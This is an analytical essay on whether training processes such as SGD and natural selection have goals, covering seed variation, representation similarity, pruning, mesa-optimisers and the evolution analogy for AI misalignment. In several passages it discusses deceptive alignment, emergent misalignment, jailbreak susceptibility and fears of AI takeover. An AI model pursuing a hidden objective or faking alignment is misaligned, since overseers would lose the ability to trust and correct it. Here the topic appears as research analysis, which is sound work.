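After a language model's main training, or pretraining, engineers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The seed affects the results of this stage too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five runs for each combination of model and training data. Further training made the models more harmful in every case, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

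*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares three seeds for each of five training methods, applied to three models. It measures how closely the models' answers agree with the Democratic Party as the mix of training examples changes. In all three models, this score varied least across seeds with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found moderate variation across seeds in the cognitive biases of language models and somewhat less in their scores on a general knowledge test. Both papers use only three seeds, so their estimates of variation are rough.

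The seed of the pretraining run may matter more than the seed of later training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 models the same safety training. The models' patterns of refusal correlated at 0.984 if they came from the same pretraining run, at 0.811 if they came from different runs on the same data, and at 0.779 if the data differed as well. Reaching a low loss on the same text evidently leaves much of this behaviour undetermined.

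In "emergent misalignment", training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one such training set to try to reach a different minimum. They found no strong run that behaved better on unrelated questions at a similar or lower loss. This is some evidence that different routes lead to the same broad behaviour, although their schedules may have missed a better minimum.

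### How to compare the inside of two networks

A network's internal representation of an input is the list of its units' responses, usually those in one layer. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, looked for matching units in separately trained image networks. They paired units one to one, predicted each unit's response from a few units in the other network, and matched whole groups of units. According to the summary in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), edge-detecting units in the early layers recur reliably, while units that respond to more meaningful content sometimes differ.

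In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced a measure that needs no matching of units, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, we work out how similar its responses are to every pair of inputs. CKA then measures how well the two patterns of similarity agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of the two networks' responses, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and shift each column so that its average is zero. Then

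$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^{T}Y\|^2}{\|X^{T}X\|\,\|Y^{T}Y\|},$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose three networks receive the same four inputs: a cat, a horse, a bicycle and a lorry. The first has one unit that gives 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and another that gives 1 for small things and −1 for large ones. The second has the same two units in the opposite order. Their CKA is $32/32 = 1$, so the order of the units makes no difference. The third has only the unit for animals and vehicles, so it represents a cat and a horse identically. Its CKA with the first is still $16/(\sqrt{32} \times 4)$, or about 0.71, so a fairly high score can hide a large difference.

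Kornblith and colleagues found that the similarity measure CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different initial weights, which earlier measures had failed to do. Van der Wal and colleagues, using other methods, also found similar representations across seeds in their language models. Runs therefore seem to agree more in their broad internal organisation than in their individual answers, though the scales are too different for an exact comparison.

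### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the much bolder claim that networks with different architectures, training data and purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive the convergence. In their account, photographs and sentences are projections of the same world, so a network trained on either may come to represent the world behind both. If they are right, training can reach the same end state from a very wide range of starting conditions.

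Part of the evidence for convergence is an artifact of how researchers measured similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA gives wide networks high scores even if they have nothing in common. For random, unrelated responses, the score is roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $d$ is the number of units in each layer and $n$ is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, it is about 0.09 for layers of 100 units and 0.5 for layers of 1,000. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more chances of a lucky match.

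Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling. They compared image networks with language models on 1,024 pictures and their captions, then assigned the captions to the wrong pictures, computed the scores again, and counted only similarity above what the shuffling produced. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. But a simpler measure, the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, kept its correlation of about 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, but not on the distances between them.

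You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that convergence is not just local. They linked all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length and checked whether two networks produced the same links. This agreement also rose with capability. Much less agreement remained when they required the distances to match as well. When a 10% mismatch removed about 60% of a link's weight, 35% to 39% of the original agreement remained. When a 1% mismatch removed that much, less than 6% remained. Agreement also rose less steeply with capability.

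*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers still disagree about what the networks are supposed to be converging on, which is a serious gap in a claim about an end state. These comparisons also use finished models that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show how much of the similarity comes from SGD.

### What SGD contributes

Runs from different seeds share an architecture, data and a training method, and any of these could make them agree. One can isolate the effect of the training method by keeping the architecture and data the same and finding low-loss networks in another way. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) does this with "guess and check", which repeatedly draws random weights and keeps only the networks that classify every training example correctly.

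A classifier that guesses at random between two classes gets 16 out of 16 examples right with a probability of 1 in 65,536, and 32 out of 32 with a probability of about 1 in 4 billion. Guess and check is therefore practical only for very small datasets. On such datasets, SGD reached zero training error from almost every set of initial weights, although random weights rarely have zero error themselves. This is good evidence of plasticity, but the case was easy because the networks had far more weights than they needed for so few examples.

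It is less clear whether SGD is also responsible for how well these networks do on new examples. *Neural Redshift* (2024) argues that random weights usually produce simple functions, and that those that fit the training data also do well on new data. It attributes this to the architecture, because the effect persisted when the loss function changed but disappeared when the architecture changed. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile earlier experiments that disagreed on this. They used binary networks, a simplified kind, and estimated how common each combination of training and test accuracy is among all possible weights. Gradient training did better than random sampling on new data, but its advantage generally shrank as the training data grew.

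Architecture also affects internal representations. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the same task clustered by architecture, whether the comparison used CKA or an older measure.

If nearly every network with a low loss has a certain trait, separate runs of SGD will usually agree on that trait just by reaching a low loss. Their agreement is then no more evidence of a further goal than ants all leaving a box by its only hole would be. Agreement would show plasticity toward the trait itself if many networks with an equally low loss lacked it and SGD still reached it from different seeds. The strategies in the BERT experiment fail this test because networks with and without the shortcut were both available, and SGD reached both.

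Methods without gradients, such as the random mutations that Whitelam and colleagues studied, can reach the end state too. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) describes a similar method. One version that could only delete weights reached 100% accuracy on the training data. Another network ended with about 1,097 of its 334,336 weights and a training accuracy above 95.5%. These results don't count against SGD's plasticity, just as a torpedo is no less goal-directed because a diver could reach the same ship. But they show that we can infer little about a training method from the fact that its runs all reach low loss.

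### Training after damage

To save memory and computation, engineers often prune a network by permanently setting many of its weights to zero. Accuracy usually falls, so they train the remaining weights further to restore it. *STARFISH* (2026) defines the aim as matching the original network's accuracy without restoring any of the deleted weights. A network that recovers this way has compensated for the lost weights, as the yeast did for its missing gene.

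Retraining a pruned network can work very well. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues cut AlexNet, an image network, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy by alternating pruning with further training. *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2025) studies an older type of network that learns the statistics of its data. It compares networks that were pruned a second time and retrained, networks that had the final number of connections from the start, and networks that were not trained after the second pruning. The last group is the control needed to test persistence. In this study, retraining did not fully reverse the damage.

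Dead units are one reason for this. Many units output zero whenever their weighted input is negative. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0,\; x - 10)$ and its inputs are always between 0 and 1. Its output is always zero, and so is the gradient for its weights. The loss may be high and a working unit might lower it, but gradient descent cannot change this unit, just as selection cannot change a population without heritable variation. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports that the share of dead units changed little during 100 further passes through the data. It went from 34.4% to 34.7% on a simple set of images, and from about 64% to about 62% on a more complex set.

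### Early deficits and late learning

A disturbance can also affect the data instead of the network. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille and Rovere (2017) trained image networks first on defective pictures and then on normal ones. Blurred pictures, which imitate a cataract in a child, caused lasting damage if the blur continued for too long, and the harm depended on when it began. Upside-down pictures had no lasting effect, because SGD made up for them with further training on the same normal pictures.

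*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds the same effect in a much simpler kind of network, whose behaviour can be analysed mathematically. There, the effect depends on the depth of the network and the structure of the data. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the original experiment and avoided almost all of the loss by raising and lowering the step size in cycles. This probably worked because engineers usually shrink the step size as training proceeds, so errors that appear late receive only small corrections. If so, the fixed schedule limited the recovery in the original experiment.

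Very long training can weaken a network's response to new tasks. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues published experiments in which networks learned thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. With standard training, accuracy fell from as high as 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. Engineers call this loss of the ability to learn "loss of plasticity". In the terms used for goal-directed systems, it is mainly a decline in persistence, because each new task is a disturbance that raises the loss, and the network becomes worse at bringing it down again.

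*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights that learned several languages. The loss began later in larger models, but doubling the size less than doubled the delay. It also occurred when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout, so it does not require abrupt changes of task.

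Dohare and colleagues found that they could keep a network learning by continually giving new random weights to a small share of its least useful units. These weights are drawn without information from the gradient about which values would help, so this step is blind in Campbell's sense. SGD then improves the new weights. The combined process is no longer plain SGD, which did not keep learning without the resets.

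## Goal-directed processes and processes that produce goal-directed systems

Training tends toward a low loss, but the network it produces need not be goal-directed. A trained image classifier labels each picture and does nothing to keep its loss low, while a chess program that plans its moves works toward checkmate whatever its opponent does. SGD can pass the feedback test when training either one, so whether a process has a goal and whether its product has one are separate questions.

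### Four combinations

| | Goal-directed product | Product without a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directed process** | An engineer builds a thermostat | A potter makes a bowl |
| **Process without a goal** | A storm assembles a thermostat by accident | A river wears a stone smooth |

The potter corrects the wall of the bowl whenever it starts to lean, but the finished bowl corrects nothing.

The accidental thermostat is very unlikely but possible. Suppose a storm in a scrapyard drops a two-metal strip onto a live wire, completing the circuit of an old heater. The strip bends as it warms, lifts off the wire at 20 °C and cuts the current. When it cools, it straightens and touches the wire again. The device's reference state is the temperature at which the strip leaves the wire, and the device passes the feedback test as well as a manufactured thermostat does.

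An engineer who builds a thermostat aims to make a working device, but the thermostat's goal is to keep a certain temperature, which the engineer may not care about.

An example's place in the table also depends on the criterion for goal-directedness. Bedau requires value, so for him the accidental thermostat has no goal if it benefits nobody. It also fails Mayr's later standard, because it has no evolved program. If persistence and plasticity were enough, erosion would move up a row, since rain and rivers wear land down toward sea level from almost any starting shape and continue to do so after an earthquake raises it.

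Natural selection produces some things that have goals and others that don't. A migrating warbler has a goal, but Okasha agrees with Mayr that static features do not. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

Whether natural selection is itself goal-directed depends on the test. Selection toward a best leg length passes the feedback test if the system includes the habitat, but fails if the system is only the population. By the tests of persistence and plasticity, selection is goal-directed in some cases, such as the sex ratio, but not in others, such as the continuous version of rock-paper-scissors. It fails Mayr's test because it has no program. Okasha thinks that if goal-directedness is a real property at all, its most promising basis is an inner representation of the end state that helps to bring that state about. Selection also fails this test,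 because nothing in a population represents the end state. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does better because its program stores the targets and compares them with the network's outputs.

### Positions on selection

Mayr and Pittendrigh put selection in the bottom row and the organisms it produces in the left-hand column. McShea puts selection in the top row, because he thinks ecological fields guide lineages as sound guides a torpedo. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023), he objects that the older definitions rule out goal-directed evolution from the start. Pittendrigh applied "teleonomy" only to living things, and a lineage is made up of living things but is not itself alive. Mayr required a program, which evolution plainly lacks.

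The objection is fair, although McShea's test tends to count against it, because the test counts the marble in the bowl as goal-directed. He also assigns goal-directedness to processes and function to their outcomes. On this view, an evolutionary trend toward flight may be goal-directed, while the wing it produces is functional.

According to Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two kinds of "agential thinking" among biologists. One treats an evolved organism as if it were an agent, as when a cactus is said to grow spines as a strategy for surviving. The other treats selection itself as an agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chose the spines. Okasha thinks that the first kind is often justified and that the second often leads to confusion.

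Treating an organism as an agent requires what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness. Wilson replies that unity comes in degrees, and that we call people agents even though their purposes often conflict.

Describing organisms as pursuing a goal can be helpful even where describing selection that way is misleading, because selection does not in general maximise fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it is helpful to describe each defector as if it were trying to leave as many offspring as possible. But if we described selection as trying to raise the population's fitness, we would wrongly predict that fitness rises as defectors spread.

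Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, although it may help learners. He notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice.

### Dennett's Mother Nature

The philosopher Daniel Dennett is much readier to treat selection as a designer. Some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing when a predator approaches, which leads it away from their chicks. The bird need not understand the reason this works, but Dennett writes that natural selection "chose" the display for that reason. He adds that Mother Nature is nobody, but he claims that we understand evolution properly only from the "intentional stance", which means treating it as a rational agent and working out what such an agent would do.

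Von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that a rational agent has beliefs as well as desires, and that beliefs do nothing to explain natural selection. We have to mention a driver's beliefs to explain a crash in which he mistook the clutch for the brake, but we never have to say that selection favoured a trait because it mistakenly believed the trait would help. A worse variant can spread by luck, but von Bülow considers this astronomically unlikely in the long run.

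That is too strong for very small populations, such as the viruses bred three or ten at a time, in which harmful mutations can keep spreading. But chance fully explains these cases, so von Bülow's main point still holds.

He also rejects Dennett's "design stance", which treats a thing as well designed for some function. An archaeologist who finds a hammer head can infer the shape of the handle from the hole, but nobody can infer one part of natural selection from another this way, because nothing designed the parts to fit together.

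Von Bülow proposes a simpler "selection stance", in which we assume only that a process persistently favours some quality, so that the things it works on come to have more of it. For natural selection, that quality is reproducing better than other members of the population. From this we can correctly predict that defectors will take over. But to work out which traits help an organism reproduce, such as a convincing broken-wing display, we still have to think about the organism's own design or aims.

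The selection stance also fits the immune system, learning by reward, and the sieving of sand, an example von Bülow calls boring. Since a sieve has no goal on most accounts, taking this stance toward a process does not imply that it has a goal. Von Bülow admits that his arguments are "at best persuasive, not compelling".

One could also try to settle the matter by definition, counting a process as natural selection only if neither mutation nor selection involves teleology. This would exclude pigeon breeding, where a person selects with a purpose, and genetic engineering, where a person chooses the mutation.

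If natural selection is defined as non-teleological, how much this proves depends on what "teleology" means. If it means foresight or intention, the definition is compatible with a population reliably returning to an equal sex ratio, even though no mutation or birth aims at that ratio. If it means any tendency to return to an end state, the definition implies that selection on the sex ratio is not natural selection, which is hard to accept.

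### From product to process

The accidental thermostat is a counterexample to the principle that a process that makes goal-seekers must itself seek a goal. But such accidents are rare, whereas selection has produced goal-seekers in enormous numbers. A better version of the principle would therefore cover only processes that produce them reliably.

Suppose a machine connects heaters to temperature sensors and, at random, wires half of them backwards. These heat a room more as it gets warmer, and they burn out on the first hot day. Every connected device that still works is then a thermostat. The process has reliably left goal-directed devices, but it did not favour thermostats as such, because a heater that was never connected to a sensor would also have survived the hot day.

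The batch ends up without faulty devices whatever the mixture at the start, so one could argue that the process is plastic and may have a goal. But then the evidence is how the batch changes, and it would be just as good if the survivors were hard stones on a beach instead of devices with goals of their own. Similarly, the fact that warblers and wolves have goals is not evidence that selection has one, so we have to look at how populations change.

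The principle also leads to a regress. If only goal-seekers can make goal-seekers, whatever gave rise to natural selection must have had a goal, and so must whatever came before that. Dennett faced a version of this problem about intentionality, the capacity of thoughts to be about things. He argued that our intentionality derives from that of natural selection, which is blind and represents nothing, and he ended the chain there. Von Bülow sees no reason to call such a source intentional. He thinks intentionality can begin with creatures like us even though a process without it produced them.

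*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* argues that if selection has shaped a behaviour, the organism does not cause that behaviour any more than a robot lawnmower causes its own mowing, since the real cause is the external "designing principle". This argument is about what deserves to be called an agent. It explains where the behaviour came from, but that does not show that selection has a goal, because a storm with no goal could also explain the origin of a thermostat it had assembled by accident.

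### From process to product

The opposite inference is that a product inherits the goal of the process that made it. This fails for a potter's bowl, which has no goal. It can also fail when the product does have a goal, because a thermostat's goal can differ from that of the engineer who built it.

Selection produces goals that conflict. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes make the plant male-sterile by stopping it from producing pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so this doesn't hurt the mitochondrial genes, but it removes one way for most of the plant's other genes to reach the next generation. According to Wilson, Okasha holds that we can regard male sterility as a goal of the mitochondrial genes, since it helps them spread, but not as a goal of the plant. Selection shaped both the plant's ability to make pollen and the genes that disable it,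 and the two would not conflict if they had simply inherited one goal from selection.

A process can also produce a system that does things the process did not shape it to do. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* points out that organisms sometimes respond well to surroundings that are new to their lineage, and selection cannot have shaped those particular responses. If a bird finds its way around a kind of obstacle that none of its ancestors met, we can't infer its present aim from the history of selection.

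### Base optimisers and learned optimisers

Machine-learning researchers draw a similar distinction between process and product. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call the training procedure the "base optimiser" and its criterion the "base objective". When the trained network is itself an optimiser, for example because it predicts the results of several plans and picks the best, they call it a "mesa-optimiser" ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the "mesa-objective".

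Whether something is an optimiser in this sense depends on its internal workings, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. The thermostat and the torpedo pass the feedback test, but they are not optimisers either, because they respond directly to an error without comparing alternatives. So a learned optimiser is only one kind of goal-directed product. An ordinary image classifier, like the potter's bowl, comes from an optimiser but is not one itself.

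Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to explain how the two objectives can differ. Engineers reward a network for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things then earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the first network will go to a door and the second to a red object.

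Suppose instead (the numbers are invented) that one training maze in a hundred has a blue door and a red object elsewhere. The door-seeker then earns an average reward of 1 and the red-seeker 0.99, a small difference that training can act on. We can therefore infer the network's goal from the base objective only if we assume that the training conditions separate that objective from its rivals, as artificial light separates the possible goals of plankton, and that training found and kept the right one. Once training stops, the network's actions no longer depend on the base objective. AI safety researchers worry about what a very capable network with the wrong objective might do.

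Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because they search through possible weights and improve them by some objective. SGD fits the objective criterion well, since the loss function is written into the program, but if the signal is a reward from a person, the optimising system has to include that person. SGD fits the search criterion less well, because it follows the slope from the current weights rather than comparing several networks and choosing the best. Evolution strategies, which try many altered copies of a network, are a clearer case of search.

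Natural selection does try out many variants, but it doesn't represent the objective anywhere. A wolf has some number of surviving pups, but nothing computes that number and uses it as a score. Taken strictly, the definition therefore excludes natural selection. It does include a breeder who has a written target. It also includes a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate solutions and computes a score for each.

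In *Mesa-Optimization*, an online reference article, Rice, Bensinger and Bloom state without qualification that natural selection is an optimisation process and that humans are its mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues are more careful. They write that evolution selects for genetic fitness "to a first approximation", and explain in a footnote that they offer the comparison as an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

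Hubinger put it more loosely in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, saying that when a trained model searches a large space for things that meet some criterion, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts". By that standard, reproductive success would be selection's objective of sorts, because selection filters a vast number of variants. By the strict definition, however, selection is not an optimiser, although it has produced human beings, who are optimisers.

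## Whether the comparison of AI training with human evolution needs selection to have a goal

AI safety researchers often cite human evolution as a warning about AI training. Their argument runs as follows.

1. For many generations, natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive fitness.
2. The humans who resulted want other things, such as sweet food and sex without children.
3. AI training also selects on one measure, a loss or a reward.
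4. So a trained system may come to want something other than what its training selected for.

Inclusive fitness counts a gene's success through its bearer's own offspring and through the relatives its bearer helps. A gene that makes a bird feed its younger siblings can spread even if the bird raises fewer chicks of its own, because the siblings often carry the same gene.

Hubinger and colleagues contrast plants, which follow rules that selection has built into them, with humans, who can plan. Planning lets people do things that none of their ancestors did, such as build computers or decide not to have children. People also seldom care how common their gene variants are. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an illustration and, "to some extent, an existence proof".

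Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put it more strongly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI's list of his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that even very hard training on an exact loss function does not make a system pursue that loss in new surroundings, and that this is what happened in human evolution, "the only case we know about". He and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, repeated the comparison for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

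These statements mix three claims that depend on different assumptions about natural selection. The betrayal claim is that humans have abandoned a goal that evolution had for them. The mismatch claim is that a process that selects for one thing can produce agents that pursue another. The rate claim is that we can infer from the human case how often, or how badly, this happens.

### Did humans betray evolution's goal?

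The betrayal claim requires selection to have inclusive fitness as its goal. Selection does steer some traits, such as the sex ratio, toward a definite state, but it doesn't raise fitness in general. Even if selection had a goal in the feedback sense, acting against that goal would not be betrayal. Someone who opens a window works against a thermostat's goal without betraying it, because a thermostat has no wishes. A potential function, meaning a quantity that selection always increases, would not be enough either. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection always raises the share of defectors, but an animal that cooperates isn't betraying anything.

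It is also unclear which goal humans are supposed to have departed from. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written debate, Jacob Cannell took the goal to be increasing the number of copies of a set of genes. Humans are very successful by that standard, since there are about eight billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. His opponent, who writes as TekhneMakre, replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, and that most people hardly try to achieve this, since few men, for example, are eager to donate sperm.

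The two standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same events. Suppose a population grows from 1,000 to 2,000 while the carriers of some gene variant increase from 100 to 150. The variant has become more numerous, but its share has fallen from 10% to 7.5%. The conclusion also depends on which organisms we count. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also produced bacteria and trees, which arguably make up more of life than humans do. Selection has nothing like a thermostat's setting to determine which standard to use or which organisms to count.

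During the debate, TekhneMakre came to agree that it makes little sense to say evolution has a utility function, a ranking of futures that an agent tries to bring about. He therefore separated two kinds of misalignment. In "values-misalignment", one agent makes another, which then tramples on its maker's goals. In "selection-misalignment", a process selects strongly for X and creates an agent that tries to achieve Y. Humans cannot be values-misaligned with evolution, because it is not an agent, but TekhneMakre thinks they are selection-misaligned with it. He concluded that the original argument survives in this form, which amounts to the mismatch claim.

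In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares agreed that evolution is not the sort of thing that can want anything. He thought this made the situation no better, because people would not much care even if evolution had wanted them to spread their genes, and an AI might care as little about what its makers wanted. This is a fair reply to the objection that the whole argument fails because evolution has no goals, but it gives no reason to expect an indifferent AI. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a critical essay, also grants that one can restate the argument without goals by treating evolution as a loss function.

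### Selecting for one thing and getting another

The mismatch claim requires only a consistent selection pressure. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 99% of the sweet things in some ancestral habitat are nourishing. Some foragers like sweet things and collect 99 units of food a day. Others work out how nourishing each thing is and collect 100, but their extra brain tissue uses 3 units, leaving 97. If the number of offspring is proportional to net food, the foragers who like sweet things go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 450 generations.

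Selection here favours nourishment, but a desire for sweetness spreads. If artificial sweeteners later reduce the nourishing share of sweet things to 60%, the sweet-lovers get 60 units, while the foragers who judged nourishment directly would still have had 97. A commenter on an essay about genetic fitness makes the same point about a dragonfly, whose brain is too small to represent fitness. A brain that could would use more energy than a dragonfly can spare.

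Selection didn't have to be goal-directed to produce a taste for sweet things, but the pressure had to last. If sweet things had been poisonous in every other generation, the animals that liked them would not have taken over. The claim doesn't need a potential function either. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection spreads even as mean fitness falls, and selection of that kind could still leave animals with a lasting taste for cheating.

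Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect mismatches in goals more than in beliefs. A hunter with false beliefs about where deer go will come home hungry, so selection and learning both correct such errors. But they do not correct a goal that leads to the right behaviour under training conditions, however badly it works elsewhere. Yudkowsky concludes that abilities carry over to new conditions further than good goals do. His reasoning applies to SGD as directly as to selection, because the training loss does not depend on what a network would do on examples outside its training data.

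Kaj Sotala challenged the premise that selection targets genetic fitness in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. In one generation, copies of the gene variant for lightness increase 45-fold and copies of the variant for darkness increase 32.5-fold. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favours lightness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming at high fitness. The arithmetic is the same if birds select for lightness by eating dark moths. In England, pollution favoured dark moths because they were better hidden, and cleaner air later favoured light ones again. Sotala therefore thinks that selection has many changing targets and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours each.

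A commenter replied that the causes run in opposite directions in breeding and in the wild. A breeder chooses lightness, and that choice determines which moths reproduce. In the wild, survival and reproduction determine which colour spreads, so they are a better description of what selection favours than any one colour is. Another commenter added that an animal population that moves between cold and warm places is under constant selection for a conditional rule, such as growing long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat.

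The mismatch claim holds whichever of them is right, because both descriptions allow a desire to persist after the conditions that made it useful have gone. In the discussion under his essay, Sotala accepts that a trained system may stop doing what its makers intended when its surroundings change. He rejects only the stronger claim that the human record gives reason to expect a change beyond recognition.

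He also doubts that people have moved far from what selection favoured. They still want sex, want children and care for the children they have. In a 2022 survey that he cites, 78% of people had or wanted children. Those who choose not to have children are weighing them against other things that selection also made them value. Soares answers that loving one's children differs from valuing inclusive fitness. Most parents would still love a child who somehow gave up having a genome, although that child would add nothing to their fitness.

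Both observations seem correct, and whether humans turned out as selected depends on the choice of X. They largely did if X is caring for offspring, but not if X is inclusive fitness.

### What one case says about the rate

The rate claim is much more demanding because it requires a measure that we fix before we judge the outcome, and some reason to put human evolution and AI training in the same class. It does not require selection to steer toward fitness or always to raise it.

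Even then, one case is weak evidence. If we begin by treating every mismatch rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, one observed mismatch raises our estimate of the chance of a mismatch from 50% to 67%. If we begin with evidence equivalent to five matches and five mismatches, the estimate rises only to 55%. Cannell would count the human case as a success, which would lower the estimate by the same amount.

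Cannell acknowledges a gap in his inference from success. He thinks a large population can do well by a measure even if most of its members do not pursue it, because their differences cancel out. This protection would be gone if a single AI took over the world. He compares that case to one medieval person suddenly gaining magical powers, and estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well on genetic fitness. He considers the remaining risk high.

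Yudkowsky also argues that humans behaved in line with inclusive fitness until after the start of farming, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and then diverged from it during a burst of new technology that included contraception. He concludes that if AI systems follow the same pattern, tests on weaker systems will not reveal the problem.

Sotala replies that people limited their families long before modern contraception. In fieldwork among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers tend to have fewer children than farmers because children are a burden to foragers but provide labor on farms. So human desires have always produced different numbers of children in different conditions. This makes the supposed sudden break look more gradual, although falling birth rates among people with plenty of food are still a large change.

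Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers a different explanation for the burst. ("Sharp left turn" is Soares's phrase for a sudden gain in an AI's abilities that its good goals do not keep up with.) Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn dies with them. Human culture lets people pass on more of it. A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.3 billion of them for each step of selection. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, Pope estimates, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI developers do not discard nearly all of their systems' learning in this way, so he sees no similar source of sudden gains for AI.

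Pope also argues that someone born in a modern city is more like a fresh network trained on different data than like a trained network in new surroundings, because a person's brain keeps learning from birth. Steven Byrnes makes a related point in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with a wide range of abilities like a person's.) He distinguishes an inner algorithm, such as a brain, from an outer algorithm that edits it, such as evolution. In his view, evolution had to find the brain's learning method by search, while human programmers write learning methods themselves. If so, AI training is more like a person's learning in childhood than like evolution.

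*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope goes too far in concluding that evolution should have no place in forecasts about AI. It argues that understanding the mechanism behind one development would not normally rule out every use of the surrounding history, and that the same standard would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. The objection holds for the mismatch claim, which does not depend on how fast human abilities grew. Pope's argument is stronger on speed, because if culture explains the burst in human abilities and AI training has no counterpart to culture, the burst is hardly evidence about AI.

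### Whether a computed loss strengthens the comparison

The third premise is firmer than the first because SGD's loss function is written in its program and selection has no equivalent. Cannell and TekhneMakre can argue about what selection favoured, but anyone can read the program to see what quantity a training run lowers.

The computed loss also makes it possible to distinguish two gaps in AI training. Hubinger and colleagues call the difference between the engineers' intentions and the loss the outer alignment problem, and the difference between the loss and the trained system's own objective the inner alignment problem. Evolution had no engineer, so the human case bears only on the inner problem. It offers no parallel to the disaster that may follow if engineers choose a bad loss and the system pursues it exactly.

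In other ways the computed loss makes the human case less informative about AI. The gradient adjusts every weight directly, while selection only favours some genes over others, and the genes then build a brain that does its own learning. Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck". He answered that people who raise it give great weight to cases where no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little weight to the one case where such a process did. His answer is a reason not to ignore the human case, but it does not show that the difference is unimportant.

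Ancestral humans also had no concept of inclusive fitness, so selection could not attach a desire to it. A language model trained on human writing has concepts of honesty and kindness, which training can build on. However, having a concept doesn't guarantee wanting what it describes. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a system that understands its training objective but serves it only as a means to some other end, which they call deceptive alignment. Early humans could not have done this because they didn't know what selection favored.

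The philosopher William MacAskill raised further differences in his review of the 2025 book. Developers can observe a system in many environments, including ones designed to expose bad behaviour, and use what they find to shape it further. They can also examine its internal workings. These advantages come from the people who run the training, much as a breeder can correct what natural selection would not. Yudkowsky had already argued in *AGI Ruin* that engineers can safely run such tests only on systems too weak to be dangerous, and that the results may not hold for stronger ones.

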